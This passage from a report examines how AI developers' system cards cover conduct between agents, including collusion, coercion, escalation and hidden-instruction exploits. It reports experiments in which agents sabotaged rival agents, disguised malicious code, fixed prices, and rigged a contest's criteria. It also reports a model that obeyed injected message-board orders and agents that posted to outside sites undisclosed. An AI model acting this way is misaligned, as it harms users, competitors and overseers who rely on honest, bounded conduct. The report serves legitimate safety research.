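| Coerciveness | Threats against an unhelpful colleague | Manager Coercion Bench |
| Deception | Lies per negotiation | Zhu and colleagues |
| Impartiality | Favouritism when grading work by Claude | Anthropic |
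| Decision theory | Adherence to causal decision theory | Anthropic |
| Persuasiveness | Wins at MakeMeSay | xAI |
| Exploitability | Hidden instructions that the agent obeys | OpenAI, xAI |

Developers already publish measurements for about half of these rows, under headings unrelated to cooperation, though some match the rows only loosely. For example, Tilli asks whether an agent can coerce effectively, while the office test measures how often a model tries to.

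She acknowledges that under her approach, earlier results may lose their value if researchers leave out an important property or define it badly. She therefore still sees a role for simulations in checking predictions about how agents with known properties will interact, which makes the choice less stark than the post's opening suggests.

Doubts about validity alone can't explain the gap, because developers publish many tests with the same weaknesses for dangers they have decided to track. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. That problem also affects tests for deception and sabotage, which developers keep running. Apollo Research considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found for Astra weak evidence, and OpenAI published them with that caveat. The EU Code similarly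 suggests that developers document how a test environment differs from the real world.

### Agents with different owners

A few years ago, most people used a model one-on-one through a chat window. Tilli describes a shift from this to deployments with many agents, which makes the parties' interests clash more often. If developers test what they sell, tests of teamwork should appear when they start selling teams of agents, and bargaining tests only when they start selling agents that deal with outsiders.

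The teams of agents that Anthropic, xAI and Google have tested or demonstrated all serve one owner, which is the arrangement the developer controls and can improve.

xAI's coverage of its team is still thin. The EU Code asks signatories to run their systemic-risk tests in conditions that match the expected use of the model, with equivalent tools and supporting software. A company that sells a team should therefore test the team. xAI signed that chapter, though its card may show less than it has told regulators.

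The explanation is also getting weaker. OpenAI's dots can already deal with outside agents if the user asks, but the company's tests of outsiders focus on attackers.

Part of the reason may be organisational. When two companies' agents negotiate, each developer is responsible only for its own, and the other belongs to a competitor or a competitor's customer. A failure between the two therefore shows up in neither company's product metrics. No developer has said this, but it would explain why developers' tests don't extend beyond their own products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in how organisations look for risks. A frontier system's capabilities depend partly on the tools and systems around it, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A price war between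 agents that each serve their own users loyally is even harder to anticipate, because it involves no misuse.

### Twenty working days

Developers have to finish model reports in time for launch, which limits testing. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a reasonable period for most tests and risks, including time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. Outside evaluators should have adequate time too. The release schedule made this hard in 2026. Anthropic published the cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only eight business days apart, so 20 business days of testing for Fable 5 would have had to start before Opus 4.8 was released.

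Outsiders have felt the pressure too. Apollo's short window with Astra was one of its reasons for doubting its own results.

Computing cost is a less convincing explanation. A vending run uses 60 to 100 million tokens, so at an assumed $10 per million tokens, five runs would cost $3,000 to $5,000. At the same rate, six Arena runs with three agents each would cost about $11,000 to $18,000. These are small sums for a company that runs thousands of audit sessions per model. Reading the transcripts takes a lot of skilled people's time, although developers already use models for a first pass.

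Lack of time could explain why some results are late or rough, but it can't easily explain why others never appear, because developers keep revising their reports after launch. OpenAI extended its message-board test to later releases within four weeks, and it had the original tests ready 52 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An organisation that wants a multi-agent test can apparently get one in less than two months.

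Outside help would reduce the burden on developers' own staff. The Code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or they can't find anyone qualified. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares that duty with what eight developers do. The access evaluators should get can include a model's internal activations, which Andon Labs would need to run the Arena while suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested. But the duty covers only systemic risks, so a developer that doesn't count cartels as one has no obligation to offer this access.

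### Results that stay private

Some of the missing tests may have been run but not published. Under the EU Code, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the most advanced models, a Model Report containing all test results relevant to systemic risk. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. This report is more detailed and more private than a system card. The public version needs only a high-level description of the results, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. If Google or OpenAI had tested its model for collusion as a source of some systemic risk, it could have given the results to the AI Office without publishing them.

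California also has a private channel. Under *SB 53*, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and can do so confidentially. OpenAI's agents found one another during internal use, so assessments of that kind of contact could well go through this channel.

At least one set of measurements exists but is unpublished, since Anthropic's reviewing model mentioned preliminary data on Opus 5 and its subagents. xAI's card also omits the findings of an outside audit.

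The evidence is mixed on whether developers withhold results because they are embarrassing. Anthropic reported the Opus 4.6 cartels deep in the card, which suggests that they may. But Anthropic also volunteered that its own training had made Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and OpenAI published a figure that a company trying mainly to avoid embarrassment would have left out. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI's customers were using, followed improper instructions on the message board 52% of the time.

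Developers may be more reluctant to publish embarrassing results that they can't yet fix. OpenAI could present Sol's 52% next to Astra's 0%, and Anthropic could present Opus 4.7's dishonesty along with the training change that reduced it. Nobody has a comparable remedy for a model that recommends nuclear threats in some runs and not in others. This is speculation, but it would explain why the reports are candid about some failures and leave other measures out.

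### What developers have said, and what the evidence favours

Developers have said very little about why particular tests are missing. The table separates their statements from what outsiders infer.

| Explanation | What a developer has said | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and law | Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and calls it "not designed to be comprehensive" | Tests that no framework names lose the competition for staff |
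| No right score | None known | Developers prefer tests where zero is clearly best |
| Doubtful validity | Anthropic: having one model play the other agents may not be realistic. OpenAI: its contact tests are still in development | These doubts keep finished results out of the reports |
| Products for one owner | OpenAI: it intends most of its agents to stay isolated in training and testing | Nobody at a developer is responsible for the other side's agent |
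| Time and cost | None known about these tests | Launch schedules crowd them out |
| Unpublished results | Anthropic published its reviewer's mention of internal measurements | Some results are embarrassing |

xAI has given the most specific reason, a technical obstacle to testing the Grok team for lying under pressure, but it affects one row of one card.

The timing of the tests that did appear is more informative than these statements. Anthropic's reports on price-fixing began with an outside firm's simulation, OpenAI's contact tests followed the July attack, and Anthropic's list of blind spots followed criticism from its reviewing model. Neither a new law nor a framework change seems to have triggered any of these. The EU Code had named collusion and conflict between AI systems a year earlier, with little visible effect on the cards.

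A combination of two explanations fits this pattern best. Frameworks and laws don't treat conduct between agents as decisive, so testing it is optional. Developers then choose optional tests that improve the product they sell, which so far has mostly been one agent or one team working for one owner. They test dealings between agents with different owners only when an outsider or an accident forces them to address the subject. Time pressure makes these tests late and thin. Doubts about whether the tests are valid and how to score them affect the form of the tests more than whether they exist, and are the strongest argument against reducing a test to one headline number.

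Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems in risk management by cause, and two of their categories apply here. The first is a lack of scientific consensus, which applies to threats because nobody can yet specify the ideal response. The second is a failure to implement what people already agree on, which applies to price-fixing and lying to suppliers. Nobody defends either practice, and ready-made tests for both exist, but most developers still don't report them.

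Unpublished results are the hardest explanation to assess, because developers could be running good tests and sharing the results only with regulators. The evidence that this isn't happening on a large scale is indirect. Anthropic's reviewing model had access to many internal Slack channels, and it described the measurements of conduct between agents that it found there as preliminary.

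## What the reports together show about uptake

The table covers ten releases by four developers and labels each of the five kinds of measure "reported", "mentioned" or "not found". A dash means the evidence doesn't settle which label applies. "Balance" is the money left at the end of Vending-Bench.

| Developer and model | Date | Team performance | Bargaining | Cooperation | Contact or collusion | Escalation | Framing |
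|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Reported | – | – | – | – | Capability |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | – | Reported (balance) | – | – | – | Capability |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Reported | Reported (balance) | – | Reported (anecdotes) | – | Capability; outside tester's note on misconduct |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Apr 2026 | Mentioned | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Capability; safety scores for the team |
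| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | – | Reported (balance) | – | Reported (in words) | – | Capability; outside tester's note |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | Reported | Reported (balance) | – | – | – | Capability |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | Reported | – | – | Reported (one audit score) | – | Capability; gap noted by the reviewing model |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | Reported | – | Mentioned | Reported (one audit score) | – | Capability; misconduct; stated blind spot |
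| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Mentioned | Not found | Not found | Reported (rates) | Not found | Unwanted contact |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 | Mentioned | – | – | – | – | Capability |

No release has a result for cooperation or escalation. All five team scores come from Anthropic, and all four bargaining results are balances from a single Andon Labs benchmark.

Developers present team scores and balances as capabilities, where higher is better, and treat cartels and unwanted contact as faults. They describe these faults with varying precision. Anthropic's early accounts of cartels are anecdotes, while OpenAI gives rates for four models on the same message board.

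Coverage grew between 2025 and late 2026, but mainly in the contact and collusion column. The two releases from 2025 have a team score and a balance. Misconduct between agents appears in February 2026, and the first detailed rates for it appear in September. Bargaining coverage fell, with no balance in the table after June. Two releases are a small sample for 2025, but developers could already report in depth on dangers they tracked. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven developers, counts more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude Opus 4 across 16 pages of the model's card.

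### Experiments published outside the cards

Anthropic measured escalation between agents in a research post, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The post came out on 13 August, between the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. It compares several models and doesn't accompany a release, so it isn't a model report.

In the main experiment, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model and sorted the endings into four types: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed on a truce, or the dispute never settled.

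Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, although in some an agent locked the others out before relenting.

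The 98% isn't purely good news for the agents' users. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The contest ended a ruinous fight, but under the deal the losers gave up the task their own users had set them. It would have been better for all three to stop and ask a human, as agents did in many of the successful episodes.

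Anthropic also tested pricing among three to eight agents that sold goods and paid the same wholesale price for them. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. A test that counts messages between agents, like OpenAI's, would miss this price matching.

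Another experiment had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong option, while each agent's private facts pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models' agents 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In the cards, by contrast, the best teams beat the best single agents, partly because a search benchmark doesn't require any agent to argue against a mistaken majority.

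There is other evidence that teamwork doesn't automatically improve with general ability. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 41 open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's LLaMA families. Among Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, accuracy on single-agent tasks rose from 0.23 to 0.64 between the first and third generations, while accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs and feelings rose only from 0.44 to 0.55. Scores on coordination problems barely moved in either family. These were written questions, and the models were much weaker than those in the table, so the result may not hold at the frontier.

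Nineteen days after the August post, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 listed limited coverage of multi-agent scenarios as a blind spot and gave no results for peers with different goals. Anthropic had such results for Mythos 5, and the truce rate made the model look good, so embarrassment is unlikely to explain the omission. It seems more likely that a separate team did the work and that the post and the card went through different publication processes.

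### What silence proves

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers privately test how their models bargain with outside agents, and that 60% of those don't report it. Of 100 developers, 30 would have run the test without reporting it, and 50 would have no test to report. So 30 of the 80 developers that report no test, or 37.5%, would have run one. Finding no mention of a test, even after searching hundreds of pages, would lower the chance that a given developer ran one only from 50% to 37.5%.

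The answer depends on both assumptions.

| Chance of testing before anyone reads the card | 20% of testers stay silent | 60% stay silent | 90% stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 13% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 71% | 78% |

When a model report doesn't mention a test, the odds that the developer ran it equal the prior odds multiplied by the share of testing developers who don't report their tests. The omission is strong evidence that the developer didn't test if that share is small, but almost no evidence if it is close to one.

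If a long, detailed card omits a test, that is stronger evidence that the developer didn't run it, because such a card has room for minor results. But the August post shows the limits of this reasoning. The Opus 5 card is more than 160 pages long and its audit has no score for retaliation between agents, yet Anthropic published an experiment on this 20 days later. The work was probably under way when the card came out, since it involved 120 long episodes for each of at least five models, though Anthropic doesn't give its dates.

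At least one developer, OpenAI, says it runs tests that it doesn't publish. In a post about its public tests of how well its models follow its rules, OpenAI says that those tests cover only text and that it uses other, internal evaluations to measure behaviour in agentic settings. It doesn't list the internal evaluations, so they may or may not involve a second agent.

*OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that on 5 September, two days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The episode makes it plausible that a larger share of developers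 know something and don't disclose it, at least until the framework takes effect.

When several model cards from one developer omit bargaining results, they are weaker evidence that it doesn't test bargaining than they seem. If a developer that tests had a 60% chance of omitting the results from each card independently, two omissions would lower the probability that it tests from 50% to 26%. But if a single policy determines whether the developer publishes bargaining results, the second omission adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 37.5%, where it was after the first.

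Anthropic publicly promised a multi-agent analysis after the Opus 5 review. If a later card lacks it, the most likely explanation is that the analysis wasn't ready, because a company that had finished it would have good reason to show that it had kept its promise.

### Rules for dealing with other agents

Research on conflict between agents could also influence the documents that developers publish to describe how they want their models to behave, even if it doesn't appear in any test. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, explicitly covers a case that the cards leave out, in which Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent negotiating for another.

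In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests. It should be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. It may treat them with suspicion if it becomes clear that they are adversarial. In general, it should apply the same values to other agents as to humans in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences between humans and AIs. Anthropic says it will probably provide more detailed guidance on settings with several AI models.

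By this standard, inventing a rival quote to get a lower price is wrong whether the supplier is a person or a program. Anthropic also promises to be open, for example in its system cards, about ways Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intends, so a reader could reasonably expect the cards to report how honestly Claude bargains with other agents. The Opus 4.6 card did so with anecdotes from Andon Labs, but the main honesty scores in the Opus 5 audit cover deception of human users.

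The rule about suspicion will be hard to follow. In the programming experiment, the agents judged their rivals to be hostile when the rivals were only following different instructions. An agent that makes this mistake can start a conflict while judging that it is following the rule. A test of the rule would need to include rivals that look hostile but aren't.

The constitution also tells Claude to treat what its subagents report as information, and to judge how far to trust it. So when Opus 5 passed on its subagents' claims without checking them, it fell short of guidance Anthropic had published six months earlier.

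thezvi, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, notices that the constitution has no explicit discussion of functional decision theory. This theory recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of a procedure that exact copies of oneself also follow, which would lead two identical sellers to hold their prices. Anthropic's audit scores how closely models follow the rival theory, causal decision theory. Anthropic thus measures a model's position in a debate without discussing the other side in its main statement of what it wants.

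The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has rules that bear on the July attack and the tests that followed. Text that a model finds through its tools has no authority unless someone entitled to give instructions has delegated authority to it, so a model should ignore orders on a message board. A model may not launch subagents without explicit authorisation, and it must make sure that every subagent keeps to the same limits and obeys requests to stop.

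OpenAI wrote the relevant rule about ten months before it published results on whether its models follow improper orders on a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke that rule. Writing a rule is a form of uptake, but readers could not tell from the rule how often the models followed it.

Under the October edition, models should also act as if the effects of their actions were real, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless somebody has told them otherwise. This would matter a great deal in tests of conduct between agents. For example, Astra's suspicion that the UK AI Security Institute's setting was simulated would not excuse attacking outside targets. OpenAI could check compliance by running the same scenario with and without strong hints that it is a simulation.

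### Research, incidents and an outside benchmark

The best evidence of why a developer took up a subject is usually what came just before.

| What appeared | Where | What came before it | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing by Opus 4.6 | System card, February 2026 | Andon Labs' simulation | Outside benchmark |
| Score for causal decision theory | Audit in the Opus 5 card, July 2026 | A 2024 set of questions by Oesterheld and colleagues | Research |
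| Three agents with clashing tasks | Anthropic's research post, August 2026 | Behaviour Anthropic saw in real use | Incident |
| Pricing game, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | The same post | Standard games from economics | Research |
| Multi-agent blind spot | Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 | Criticism by Anthropic's reviewing model | Internal review |
| Contact tests | Astra card, September 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Incident |

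Research accounts for two rows, and neither produced a prominent result in a card. One is a single score out of 57 and the other is in a research post. The benchmark and the incidents led to more visible changes. The literature on cooperation was probably not the main driver. Hammond and colleagues published their taxonomy in early 2025, and the first result on collusion or conflict appeared in a card about a year later, from a start-up's business simulation.

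Incidents and research can work together: incidents tend to determine when a developer starts testing, and research affects what it measures. For example, real use gave Anthropic a reason to study clashing instructions, and its sorting of the results into force, passivity and truce resembles how conflict researchers describe outcomes.

A serious weakness of relying on incidents is that developers will learn first about the failures that are easiest to notice. OpenAI's agents drew attention partly because their traffic brought down a software store, and Hugging Face noticed an intrusion. If shopping agents across a city quietly settled on the same high price, nothing would crash and no company would receive an alert.

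The citations in the cards show little uptake beyond Anthropic's use of work by Oesterheld and colleagues. Outside researchers, however, cite one another. Li and colleagues, in their review of safety benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues both refer to Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy.

Personal and financial links to developers are also weak evidence of uptake. Staff at some developers helped write that taxonomy, and industry money helped pay for *GT-HarmBench*. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose companion report on AI agents lists "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing their risks. These links strongly suggest that the companies have heard of the subject, but none of them shows that a developer changed a test.

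### What outside audits score

We found no published audit that scores system cards on their coverage of conduct between agents. The best-known comparison, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts give the grades, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. None of the indicator titles mentions multi-agent conduct, although a reviewer could still consider it under a broader heading such as dangerous capability evaluations.

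OpenAI came first for risk assessment with a grade of C+, partly because of its broader set of evaluations. The Astra contact tests came out three months after the evidence cutoff, so they did not affect the grade. A company can evidently lead this part of the index without publishing a test of how its agents treat other people's agents.

The AI Agent Index comes closer, because it examines agents as products instead of the models inside them. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the researchers found no public information for 198 of 1,350 entries (about 15%). The gaps are concentrated in the "Safety" and "Ecosystem Interaction" categories. Only four agents had their own system cards. Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its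 model. This fits ClashBench's finding that the same model broke other agents' work at different rates in different harnesses. But the index records whether information exists, so a filled entry doesn't show that a developer tested its agent against a rival's.

Other audits examine how well developers report the tests they did run. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist based on 25 earlier works and reviews 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems to see how thorough current practice is. The checklist covers six types of information, including who did the evaluation, its scope, the method and the evaluators' access. A report with no multi-agent test could do very well on such a list if it described its other tests properly.

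Such checks would still matter for multi-agent results, which are especially hard to reproduce. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, because the results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic's card still disclosed more about comparisons and leaked test answers than the OpenAI and Google cards Simula reviewed. Reproducing a result from a market of several agents also requires the same rival models, and developers withdraw old models.
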